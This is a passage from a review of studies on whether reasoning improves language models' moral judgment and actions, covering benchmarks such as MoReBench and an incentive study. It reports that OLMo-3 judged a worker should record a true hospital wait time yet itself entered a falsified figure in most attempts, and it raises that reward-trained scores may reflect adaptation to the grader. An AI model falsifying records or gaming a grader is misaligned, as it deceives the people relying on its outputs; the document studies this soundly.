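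This mismatch was smallest in DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, and Kasat and colleagues suggest that training focused on reasoning reduces it. But those two models are also among the largest they tested, and gpt-oss-120b, another reasoning model, had one of the largest mismatches. The pattern therefore provides little evidence about what reasoning training does.

The measure is also questionable. Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for a choice, not the choice itself. Someone could defend stealing the drug because life matters more than property, or because the man would be lonely without his wife, so it is hard to assign the theft alone to a stage. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge a possible circularity, since the highest stages resemble the language that developers train models to use. The judge models had similar training and may reward that language.

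Even a match wouldn't prove that the explanation caused the decision. Testing that requires altering the trace, as in the experiments on performative checks.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compares models' advice with their stated values. For each of 500 situations in which someone seeks advice, four models rated whether the advice should encourage each of ten basic values, such as security and self-direction. The models then wrote the advice, either directly or after four steps of reasoning. The table shows how well the values in the advice matched the ratings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random labels score about 0.30.

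| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Reasoning lowered the match between a model's advice and its stated values in three of the four models. It may not have made the advice worse, because the score treats an omitted value as neutral. A model that decides after reflection to concentrate on one or two values would lose points, even if the person asking would prefer focused advice. Still, the result is evidence that reasoning does not automatically bring a model's advice into line with its stated values. Rakshit and colleagues improved the match more by having a second system correct the finished advice than by having it correct the reasoning.

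### Deliberating before acting

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether models act on their own judgment when they have a reason not to. In one of the 248 scenarios, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. A wait below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. The model had to choose whether to record the true figure, record 29 minutes, or ask for an extension.

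The model judged what Dana should do in one call and chose an action in Dana's position in another. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that Dana should record the true figure, but entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. In the scenarios that met the study's screening criteria, it acted against its own judgment about one time in five. Part of this gap could arise because the model reasoned before judging but chose its action with a single letter. A gap remained, however, when both answers were single letters.

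Reblitz-Richardson then asked two models that showed the gap, OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to reason about what was at stake before acting. Extra text of any kind might change the choice, so in a control condition the models restated the situation without evaluating it, with the same 512-token limit.

Moral reasoning lowered the probability of the norm-breaking action by 7.7 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 35.0 points in Llama, compared with the restatement. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the limit only 8% of the time and Llama 90%. In OLMo-3, a restatement with one added sentence naming the norm had about a third of the effect of reasoning, so some of the benefit may come from reminding the model of a rule rather than from weighing considerations.

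This is the best evidence here that moral deliberation can change what a model does. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is an ordinary model that reasoned only because it was prompted to, so the effect doesn't depend on the kind of training that produces reasoning models.

In nearly all of these scenarios, following the rule was also the less harmful choice. Reblitz-Richardson therefore had language models write another set of scenarios and kept 264 in which following a written approval rule would let someone outside the situation suffer a loss. The tested model could follow the rule, break it openly to prevent the loss, or contact the person in charge, which would be too late to prevent it.

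Moral reasoning made both models less likely to prevent the loss, by 7.6 points in OLMo-3 and 5.0 in Llama. OLMo-3 moved toward following the rule, while Llama moved toward contacting the person in charge. gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, prevented the loss in 54% of scenarios when it answered immediately and in 25% when it reasoned as it normally does. With reasoning, it switched directly from breaking the rule to following it in 42 scenarios, and from following it to breaking it in 2.

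When gpt-oss-20b judged the same cases separately with reasoning, its judgment matched the action it had chosen with reasoning, rather than the one it had chosen without, in 25 of the 31 cases that distinguished the two. Reasoning therefore made the model's actions more consistent with its own judgment but less protective of people. Reblitz-Richardson, who reviewed ten of the scenarios, chose to break the rule in nine of them. All 264 scenarios involve the same kind of rule, so models may respond differently to other conflicts between rules and harm.

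### Noticing what matters

A check can also improve a moral judgment by finding a consideration the model overlooked. *MoReBench* (2025) tests for this with 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by experts, most of whom have doctorates related to moral philosophy. Each criterion describes something good reasoning about the case should include or avoid, such as identifying an affected person or explaining a trade-off. The experts weighted the criteria from −3 to +3, and gpt-oss-120b judged which ones a model's reasoning trace met.

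*MoReBench*'s criteria don't favor a particular verdict. In a test on 30 dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets scored about the same (0.53 and 0.55). The benchmark therefore measures the quality of the argument for a verdict, not whether the verdict is right.

On average, the reasoning traces of 14 models met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 53% of those for identifying relevant considerations and 48% of those for weighing considerations logically. The score for avoiding harmful advice is high partly because a model can meet most of those criteria by leaving something out. In a dilemma about using AI in mental health care, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients.

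If skills learned on math and code transferred strongly to moral reasoning, models that excel at math and code might be expected to do well on *MoReBench* too. *MoReBench* compares models' scores on its benchmark with their results on four others, including the 2025 AIME for math and LiveCodeBench for code. It reports correlations from −0.245 to 0.216 and concludes that performance on math and code doesn't predict moral reasoning.

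That conclusion is stronger than the data support. With 14 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. The comparison also mixed full traces from open models with summaries from most closed models, and summaries have less room to meet the criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model in math, satisfied only 27% of the criteria for logical weighing, compared with 65% for the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose full trace was available.

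Length also makes small models look better. In several model families, the smallest model scored highest, probably because it spelled out more steps. When the researchers adjusted for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families they compared. A model could also reason well about an ethical question without writing down everything an expert would list.

Developers can train for these criteria directly. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used *MoReBench* criteria as the reward in reinforcement learning. Its best method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.37 to 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1. The grader was a small model trained to imitate GPT-5's verdicts, and it matched 87% of them on the main set. As with the preference-based scoring of essays, a higher score could reflect better reasoning or better adaptation to the grader.

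### What training on math and code contributes

None of the comparisons between thinking and instant answers isolates the effect of math training. The models also learned from ordinary text, examples of good conversation and human preferences, and any of these may shape how they reason about ethics. Turning off reasoning also leaves the math training in place, because the same model produces both answers. If math training had improved a model's moral judgment in both modes, the comparison would miss the improvement.

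Comparisons between stages of training give more direct evidence. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much more an incentive affected OLMo-3's actions than its judgments when the model answered immediately, without reasoning. The difference was 1.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, and the final stage, RLVR, raised it by 0.4 points. That increase may only reflect a general tendency to give more extreme probabilities. RLVR didn't bring the model's immediate actions closer to its judgments, though it might still have improved what the model does after reasoning.

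*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) provides some evidence for transfer from code. The researchers started with a model that had been further trained on compassion for animals, then fine-tuned one copy on programming and another on general helpfulness. On English questions from a benchmark of moral reasoning under uncertainty, the starting model scored 58.0%, the programming copy about 72% and the helpfulness copy 46.4%. The programming copy beat the starting model on 12 of 16 dimensions.

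That is a large gain from training with no obvious moral content. But the copies were trained by supervised fine-tuning, not RLVR, and the scores don't show whether the programming copy checked its answers more or gave better first answers. In Hindi, the two copies ranked in the opposite order, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences in how often the models replied in the right language.

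*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared instruction-tuned and reasoning-tuned versions of OLMo 3 on matched moral prompts. The type of training affected how much a model's judgment of what someone should do differed from its prediction of what people would do. A larger difference isn't necessarily better or worse. The two versions also differ in more than training on math and code.

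*Olmo 3* (2025) describes OLMo 3 models that avoid much of this confusion because they were trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning in a single area, including one trained on math. None of the studies of moral judgment described here tested them.
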